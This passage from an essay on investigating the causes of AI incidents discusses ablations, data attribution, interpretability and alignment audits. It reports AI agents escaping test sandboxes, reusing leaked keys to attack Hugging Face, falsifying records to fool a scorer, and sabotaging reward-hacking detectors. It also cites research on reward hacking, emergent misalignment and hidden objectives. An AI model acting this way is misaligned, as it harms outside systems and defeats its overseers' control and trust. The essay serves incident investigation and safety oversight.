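After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. This is good evidence that the prompt was not the whole cause. OpenAI then added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding product, Codex. By also publishing a command that removes this instruction for users who want the goblins, OpenAI effectively admitted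 that the model still had the disposition.

OpenAI has removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It gives no goblin rate for a model trained after both changes, and that rate would not separate their effects anyway. The finding therefore rests on several consistent observations, without an ablation. The reward very probably contributed to the behaviour, but the size of its effect is still unmeasured.

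Several features of this case made the cause easy to isolate. A text search can count the word "goblin" without relying on a judge whose standards might change. OpenAI applied the suspected reward under one named condition, which provided a comparison group, and the habit was common enough to measure in everyday traffic. The causes of flattery and infrastructure probing are harder to isolate because these behaviours take many forms, and an investigator may not find a single reward that affects them in only one setting.

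The case also shows how a slight preference can produce a noticeable habit. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, and the reward raises the odds of a mention by 1% with each update to the weights. After 500 updates, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and roughly 1.4% of answers mention a goblin. Nobody reading a few answers from a single update would notice a 1% change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such training pressures, because discussion of why traits become more common had been mostly qualitative.

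### Retraining without the suspected cause

An ablation turns the but-for test into an experiment, provided the developer keeps everything except the suspected influence as similar as possible. It requires the original data, the training software and a great deal of computing power, so in practice only the developer can do it for a large model. Developers can use less computing power by restarting from a late checkpoint or using a smaller model, although a smaller model may never show the behaviour.

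Replacing the suspect tasks with ordinary ones of similar difficulty gives a fairer comparison than deleting them. If a developer deletes a tenth of the tasks without replacing them, the new model has also had less training, and it may probe less simply because it is less capable.

The developer also needs to know how much the results vary by chance between training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with the same recipe can produce somewhat different models. If repeated runs give failure rates between 25% and 35%, a fall from 30% to 29% could easily be chance, while a fall to 4% is convincing. Testing each model on more tasks doesn't solve this, since it only measures those two models more precisely.

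### Two influences with equal shares

Even a perfectly executed ablation can mislead when influences interact. The table gives failure rates for two invented cases. In each case, the model fails 3% of the time with neither influence A nor B and 30% of the time with both.

| Training | Case 1: either is enough | Case 2: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither influence | 3% | 3% |
| A alone | 29% | 4% |
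| B alone | 29% | 4% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

In the first case, removing either A or B alone lowers the rate from 30% to 29%. An investigator who tried each ablation separately might conclude that neither influence matters, although together they account for nearly all of the failures. As with the two leaking compressors, the developer has to remove both. In the second case, removing either one lowers the rate to 4%, so the developer can choose whichever is easier to change.

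It's tempting to summarise such results by giving each influence a share of the blame. The usual way to do this fairly is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. The analyst adds the influences in every possible order, notes how much each one raises the failure rate when it arrives, and takes the average:

- In case 1, A adds 26 points if it comes first (3% to 29%) and 1 point if it comes second (29% to 30%). The average is 13.5.
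- In case 2, A adds 1 point if it comes first (3% to 4%) and 26 points if it comes second (4% to 30%). The average is again 13.5.

B gets the same 13.5 points in both cases, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 27 points. The shares are correct, but a developer who sees only them can't tell whether removing one influence will eliminate almost all of the increase or almost none of it. The four failure rates are more useful, so a report that gives shares should print the rates beside them.

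It helps to test an influence by adding it to a clean model as well as by removing it from the finished one. In case 1, adding A alone raises the failure rate from 3% to 29%, which reveals A's effect immediately. In case 2, adding A raises the rate by only one percentage point, so removal is the better test. Running both tests requires all four models. With ten suspected influences, a full set would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, models, so developers have to group the influences. For a diffuse cause, it makes sense to remove a whole class first, such as all user ratings, and to divide it further only if the failure rate falls.

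### Estimating the effect of single examples

Data attribution is an attempt to predict the result of an ablation without performing it. In one common approach, the investigator works out which small changes to the weights would make a particular output more likely. She then works out how each training example pushed the weights. An example that pushed them in a similar direction gets a positive score, and one that pushed them the other way gets a negative score. In symbols, the score of a training example z for an output y is approximately

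∇log p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

Each ∇ term is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and H corrects for the model being more sensitive to some changes than to others. Suppose a toy model has two weights and needs no correction. Increasing the first weight makes the output more likely and changing the second has no effect, so the output's list is (1, 0). A training example with the list (0.2, 0.9) then scores 0.2, and one with (−0.1, 0.5) scores −0.1.

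A real model has billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate H. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion weights. The texts that most influenced an output tended to share its theme in the larger models, but often only its wording in the smaller ones. Influence was also typically spread over many texts, as one would expect of a diffuse cause.

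A high score is a prediction that the investigator can check by retraining without the highest-scoring examples. A low score doesn't rule an example out, because the scores estimate the effect of removing that example alone. In the first case above, where either influence is enough, the examples behind both could score close to zero. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so removing an early attempt would change the later ones. A score calculated from the existing transcripts doesn't account for that change.

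### Looking inside the model

An investigator with access to the weights can also look for patterns of internal activity that accompany a behaviour. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. She can compare the features before and after training to see what changed.

So far the investigator has only a correlation between a feature and the behaviour. She can test whether the feature causes the behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the feature while the model runs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, used this method to study models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning. It identified a feature associated with toxic characters in text. Strengthening that feature made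 an ordinary model give malicious answers more often, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models give them less often.

This is good evidence that the feature helps produce the behaviour, but it doesn't identify what in training made the feature active. In the compressor example, it is like proving that oil on the floor makes people slip without finding where the oil came from. Tracking the feature across checkpoints can narrow down when it became important, and an ablation can then test what was happening in training at that time.

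### When the data do not look suspicious

Wang and colleagues studied models with a behaviour whose cause can be hard to find by reading the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. One such answer was that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. An investigator who searched the fine-tuning data for hostility to humans would have missed the cause, because the data contained only programming requests and insecure code.

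A control experiment showed that the insecure code alone did not cause the behaviour. The researchers trained another model on insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly malicious. The relevant difference seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant, which deceives its user in the original dataset but helps with a lesson in the control. Counting the insecure programs in each dataset would not reveal this difference.

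In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew a model could cheat on. Once the model learned to cheat, it also did worse things that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of tests, it tried to sabotage software for detecting reward hacking. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Investigators therefore could not have predicted the other misbehaviour just by counting rewarded cheats.

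In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning. Language models that screened the lists could not reliably detect the trait, and a human reader probably couldn't either.

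The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that when a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small step of training on the teacher's output moves it towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. This suggests testing whether a trait passes to a model of the same family but not to an unrelated one trained on the same data. If so, the visible content of the data probably doesn't carry the trait.

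Developers often train models on text from earlier models, as OpenAI did in the goblin loop. Filtering out creature words removes explicit mentions of goblins, but it's an open question whether a model with the goblin habit can pass it on through answers that don't contain those words. OpenAI's post doesn't report a test of this. An ablation would detect the effect if the developer removed all of the suspect model's text, including text that looks harmless.

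### Audits with a known answer

Investigators of a real incident cannot look up the true cause to check their findings. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore created a known cause by training a model to do whatever it believed automatic raters would reward, even when users would not want it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in such raters, for example a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and found that it also exploited the other five.

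Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without being told its hidden objective. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get the model to reveal the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

This is the best-known evidence that access matters, but it comes from four teams and one model. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which they needed more. The planted cause was also unusually easy to recognise once found, because the training documents described the biases in plain English. A team searching for the cause of GPT-4o's flattery would have had no document explaining that raters favour flattering answers.

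Later work has tried to make such audits repeatable. In a 2025 follow-up, Anthropic gave the same model to an automated investigator, which found the root cause in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%, which suggests that single investigations often pursue the wrong explanation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) then provided a set of 56 test models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on examples of it, which supports the worry that the original game was too easy. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help an automated investigator. The benchmark tests only whether an investigator can identify the hidden behaviour, so a high score would not prove that a method can trace the behaviour to its source in training.

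### What outside investigators ask for and what they get

METR proposed in July 2026 that companies record incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, one question METR wants answered is whether the behaviour emerged suddenly. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

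Soon afterwards, METR and Redwood Research carried out an investigation of the narrower kind at OpenAI. The table compares the access METR requested with the access its investigators received.

| Access in METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
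| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Classifiers run over the training data, to count similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ablations, for the most thorough investigations | Outside the agreed scope |

On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues worked with a small set of transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the message board. But tens of thousands of agents took part in those tests, and the investigators saw almost no transcripts from agents that had not interacted with it. They could describe how agents joined the attack, but without a comparison group they could not show how those agents differed from the others.

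The research model was unavailable because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This protects other people's systems, but it also rules out replays, from which Anthropic had learned a lot about Mythos 5. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so someone could still run them later in a sealed environment. Incident plans should probably provide for such runs from the start, because investigators can't tell from transcripts alone how a model would have behaved if one condition had been different.

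Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (October 2026). They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The access should make it easier to search training records and to question the people who ran the training.

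An outside investigator who is allowed to see a developer's records still needs computing power to run an ablation, and the developer would otherwise use that computing power for its own models. She could instead specify the experiment and have the developer run it. She would choose which influence to remove, what to replace it with and how to measure the result, and write down in advance what each explanation predicts. The developer would then have little room to choose a favourable comparison afterwards, and the training data could stay on its premises.

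## Using the finding for fixes, reports and other models

A company's next steps depend largely on which cause investigators name. If they blame OpenAI's package store for the Hugging Face intrusion, engineers can repair or remove the store and keep testing the same model. If they instead blame what the model learned in training, a better store is not enough, and other models with similar training become suspect too.

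### Choosing a corrective action

Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to guarding people against it, and guarding people to warning them. For the oily factory floor, the company could buy a compressor that runs without oil, put a wider tray under the old one, or hang up a sign. The sign is the cheapest, but it works only if people read it and take care. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) warns inspectors that companies sometimes overuse new procedures and staff training as remedies, and asks them to consider design changes.

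An AI developer can withdraw a model, retrain it, change its harness or monitor it. Withdrawal is the surest way to remove the hazard. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. But the hazard may return if the developer trains the next model in the same way. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argues that some risks appear only when a system is used in real conditions, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). This is a reason not to withhold models for too long, but it hardly applies to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

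Retraining is also an attempt to remove the hazard, but it often only makes the behaviour rarer, and the developer can't inspect the weights to confirm that the disposition is gone. Retraining can also teach models to hide undesirable behaviour, as happened in research cited by Ezell and colleagues in which developers penalised models for reasoning about reward hacking.

A change to the harness can fall anywhere in the engineer's order. Cutting a network connection removes a hazard, requiring approval for risky commands is a guard, and a system prompt line telling the model to stay within bounds is a warning. Warnings may help a lot, since OpenAI's production harness and prompt together reduced attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. But they depend on the model following them, and many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after writing that it was outside their task. Monitoring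 is a guard only if somebody can act on an alert in time. The alert of June 27 was correct, but the run continued for another week.

The named cause helps a developer choose a fix. The developer can correct a wrong server setting, or delete a batch of poisoned documents and retrain. A diffuse cause probably calls for changes to a whole class of rewards, which take longer and may only partly work, so the developer needs safeguards in the meantime. If nobody has tested the suspected cause, it makes sense to start with measures that would help under every plausible explanation. For example, a sealed sandbox protects other companies whether an agent learned to probe systems from rewarded shortcuts or from text about hacking.

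### OpenAI's action plan

OpenAI published a plan with its technical report in August 2026. The table lists the plan's main measures, and some steps the company had already taken, with the causes they address.

| Cause | OpenAI's response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A package store that gave agents a way out and a place to meet | Removed the store; restricted outbound connections; required high-risk agents to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls | Routes that nobody has found yet |
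| Tests without production safeguards | Monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions; restrictions on any model that it switches back on | Tests of full capability still require switching some safeguards off |
| Rewards for cheating and probing | Reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour; thresholds for intervening in a run; more safety examples in pretraining | No published test of the effect |
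| Unauthorised messages between agents | Training agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels | Agents may still open such channels |
| Warnings that did not stop the runs | Faster alerts, a default pause and clearer authority to stop a run | Staff have to follow the rules under pressure |
| Tasks with no honest solution | Switched off ExploitGym | Faulty tasks in other tests and in training |
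| Persistence and large reasoning budgets | Shut down the research model | Later models that OpenAI trains to persist |

The new alert rule suits the cause it addresses. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders in June would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

There is some evidence that the monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that OpenAI had replayed the July activity with its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had already studied what those agents did. A new incident in September was more informative.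 A model in training reached the internet through a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Detection had improved a great deal, but a different fault had caused containment to fail again. The September incident is also only one case, and such reports might never include breaches that the monitor missed.

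The training measures are harder to judge because OpenAI promises thresholds based on severity but gives no figures for them, and sets no target for how often a retrained model breaks out. The NRC expects companies to choose a measure of success for their corrective actions. OpenAI could use the evaluation it built after the intrusion, which measures how often a model compromises infrastructure, and publish the results for each new model.

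Two of the measures might also conflict. OpenAI's monitors detect misbehaviour partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and the company does not say whether its new reward models will read it too. If they do, training with them could lead agents to hide the signs that the monitors rely on.

OpenAI blamed the intrusion on unsolvable tasks and persistence, and these are the clearest omissions from its plan. Switching off ExploitGym removed that test's impossible tasks, but OpenAI admits that technical faults also make some of its training tasks unsolvable. Its plan to train models to be more honest about failure may help, since an agent willing to report failure has less reason to cheat. Checking tasks in advance and giving agents a way to quit would be more direct, and Anthropic's replays suggest that a command for quitting can work. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a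 post that OpenAI published alongside the technical report, has a section on "Difficult tasks without a safe exit", but the plan in the report contains no measure aimed at such tasks.

It may have deliberately left persistence unchanged, since it considers persistence crucial for complex work. That would be reasonable if the other measures are strong enough to hold against agents that keep trying for days.

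Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found some good measures in OpenAI's plan but thought the company wrongly regarded the problem as mostly prosaic. The criticism is only partly fair, because the plan includes changes at every stage of training. However, an inspector could check most of the security measures, such as running agents in a virtual machine, while many of the training measures are aims, such as "improving" the coverage of reward models.

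NRC inspectors list completed and planned corrective actions separately and come back to check the planned ones. The same practice would help readers of OpenAI's plan, which puts both kinds under the heading "Changes made". By August 26, OpenAI had removed the package store but was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company.

OpenAI also gave itself time to make the changes. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement from August 18, that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and that many other research workloads would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. The second pause is more useful as a corrective action because work resumes only when somebody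 has fixed the problem. According to Infobae, Altman later said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work.

### Where else the cause may be at work

A company that has found the cause of one incident also needs to know where else that cause could do harm. For the nuclear industry, NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022) defines two reviews for this purpose. In a review of the extent of condition, investigators look for the same faulty condition in other places. In a review of the extent of cause, they look for other places where the same root cause may be present, even if the visible problem there is different. After the compressor accident, investigators would look for other cracked seals in the first review and for other machines that nobody inspects, including ones without seals, in the second.

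In an example from the NRC, staff at a power station had wrongly aligned the safety injection system, which delivers emergency cooling water to the reactor. The fire protection team realised that the root causes could affect its own equipment, because the fire suppression systems used the same method of tagging and alignment. The plant then changed the control procedure for fire suppression and trained the team.

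ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires an organisation that finds a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) to check whether similar ones exist. What it finds depends on how it describes the first one. If a developer has requirements for its sandboxes but none for how its models behave in them, it may look only for other leaky sandboxes.

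The next table applies the two reviews to three suspected causes of the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Suspected cause | The same condition elsewhere | Models under suspicion | How to narrow the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty test environment | Other sandboxes with a route to the internet or a shared service | Every model that ran in it, because agents could have copied answers or followed other agents' notes | Search the logs and repeat important tests in a sealed environment |
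| Unsolvable tasks | Other tests and training tasks that nobody has checked | Every model given that benchmark | Compare each model's behaviour on solvable and unsolvable tasks |
| Rewards for out-of-bounds behaviour | Other training runs that gave such rewards | Every model trained in a similar way | Give each model the same test, and run an ablation |

The first condition did exist elsewhere. According to OpenAI, on May 26 agents in an unrelated project used a different service, a cache of web pages, to set up a relay to the open internet. On June 17, agents exchanged messages on a second installation of the package store. If a review had begun when staff first saw the message board in late May, it might have found these problems before July.

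### Suspecting too few models or too many

If the analysis stops at the test environment, an unchanged model can appear safer than it is. Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox in 5% of runs and escapes in 2%. The company seals the sandbox and repeats the test. The model still tries in 5% of runs but never gets out. If the company counts only escapes, it will see the rate drop from 2% to zero. That drop is good evidence about the sandbox, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to run the model somewhere less secure. The company should count attempts as well.

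The same problem could have arisen in July. OpenAI's timeline lists three attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package store. All three failed, but agents got through less than two days later. For a similar reason, the NRC does not return a plant to normal oversight just because the performance indicator that prompted closer oversight has recovered. Inspectors must first be satisfied that the company understands the causes and has adequate plans to correct them.

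This matters to customers because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, is publicly available. It ran about 5% of the agents involved, according to Wijk and colleagues. That share doesn't prove that it is less inclined to attack than the research model, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare their rates without knowing how many agents the company launched on each. If the sandbox were the whole cause, the earlier safety evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol would need no revision, but if training contributed, the model's safety would depend more heavily on the safeguards in OpenAI's products.

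A third model raises a similar question. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as Astra, the major model it was about to release, but had different post-training, the later stages of training that shape much of a model's behaviour. That difference is reassuring about Astra only if the behaviour came from post-training. It could also have come from something the two models shared, or mainly from the presence of the keys. Testing both models in the same sealed environment, with the same keys available, would help show whether Astra had a similar tendency.

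An untested training cause can also lead investigators to suspect too many models. "Trained in a similar way" could describe almost any current agent, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all of today's leading language models. In one of the invented cases discussed earlier, a model fails often only when two training influences are both present. An investigator who had noticed only one of them would suspect every model that had it, including those that were nearly as safe as a clean model. Withdrawing them all would be expensive and achieve little. After several false alarms, people might also take less notice of the next warning.

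A company can still act broadly before it knows the cause, as long as it treats the action as temporary. OpenAI did this when it shut down the research model's whole family, which it reported complete by July 23. On July 29 it had to shut down another saved copy it had missed, so a developer evidently needs a good inventory of its models before an incident. Guidance from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, recommends considering the extent of condition throughout an investigation, because new information can change it. For AI, the list of suspect models should shrink or grow as test and ablation results arrive.

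### What companies have to report

Sidhu and colleagues described the European and Californian rules in July 2026. Both set deadlines mainly by the harm, which is usually easier to establish than the cause. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if somebody has died, and 15 days for other serious incidents. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not cover near misses. By contrast, the NRC expects a company to explain why it didn't catch a problem at an earlier, less serious stage. For the Hugging Face intrusion, that would mean explaining what happened to the warnings of May and June.

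California's law on advanced models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most of the definition concerns actual harm, but one part covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, and deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. New York has adopted the same definition for its RAISE Act.

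It is debatable whether the July intrusion would meet this part of the definition. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception. But they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which may not count as one of OpenAI's controls, and somebody would have to judge the increase in risk. If an analysis stopped at the package store, it would describe a security flaw and leave out the deception, so the question might never come up. The depth of the analysis can therefore affect whether a company recognises that it has something to report.

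The short deadlines also make companies more likely to name deployment causes in their first reports. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20 and published its technical report 37 days later. Anthropic found its three incidents by July 24 but did not publish its revised explanation until September 9. If each company had filed a report after 15 days and never updated it, Anthropic would probably have blamed the harness and operations, and OpenAI would have filed three weeks before it published its account of the training. Quick reports are still useful for warning other companies, provided regulators ask for a later report on the cause.

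Ezell and colleagues noted that the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which left the method of root-cause analysis open, also asked for the "chain of events" behind an incident. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still considered the lack of robust reporting templates a central problem and proposed their own template.

A regulator doesn't necessarily have to prescribe a method. The NRC lists eight common ones, including fault trees and a "why staircase" that resembles five whys, and lets companies choose others. It then judges the result by four tests:

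- The problem would not have occurred without the root cause.
- It will not recur if the company corrects that cause.
- The correction will also prevent similar problems.
- The company can realistically make the correction.

The flaw that agents exploited in June fails the second test as a root cause of their escapes, because the agents were back online within days of its repair. But the second test is too strict for language models, since a large drop in the failure rate is often the best achievable result. The result of the fourth test depends on who is investigating. A business that buys access to a model can't retrain it, so the cause it can correct may be the permissions it gave the model, while the developer can look for earlier causes. Their reports could name different root causes for the same incident, and a regulator would need both reports.

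The NRC also warns against several mistakes that would be easy to make in reports on AI. "Misalignment" may only be another name for the behaviour, "training data" is a category of causes, and "the agent broke its instructions" identifies a violation without explaining it. NRC inspectors must challenge the company's investigation but don't have to repeat it. The agency expects this to take 16 to 40 hours for a single issue of the least serious kind that triggers such an inspection. That is far less than the weeks or months METR expects a full investigation of an AI incident to take, although a reviewer would still need access to the company's evidence.

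The Hugging Face intrusion has also led to a lawsuit. In November 2026, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough supervision, and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Altman rejected this account. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reported a further allegation that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27. If this is true, outsiders estimating how widespread the cause is have had only about a third of the known cases.
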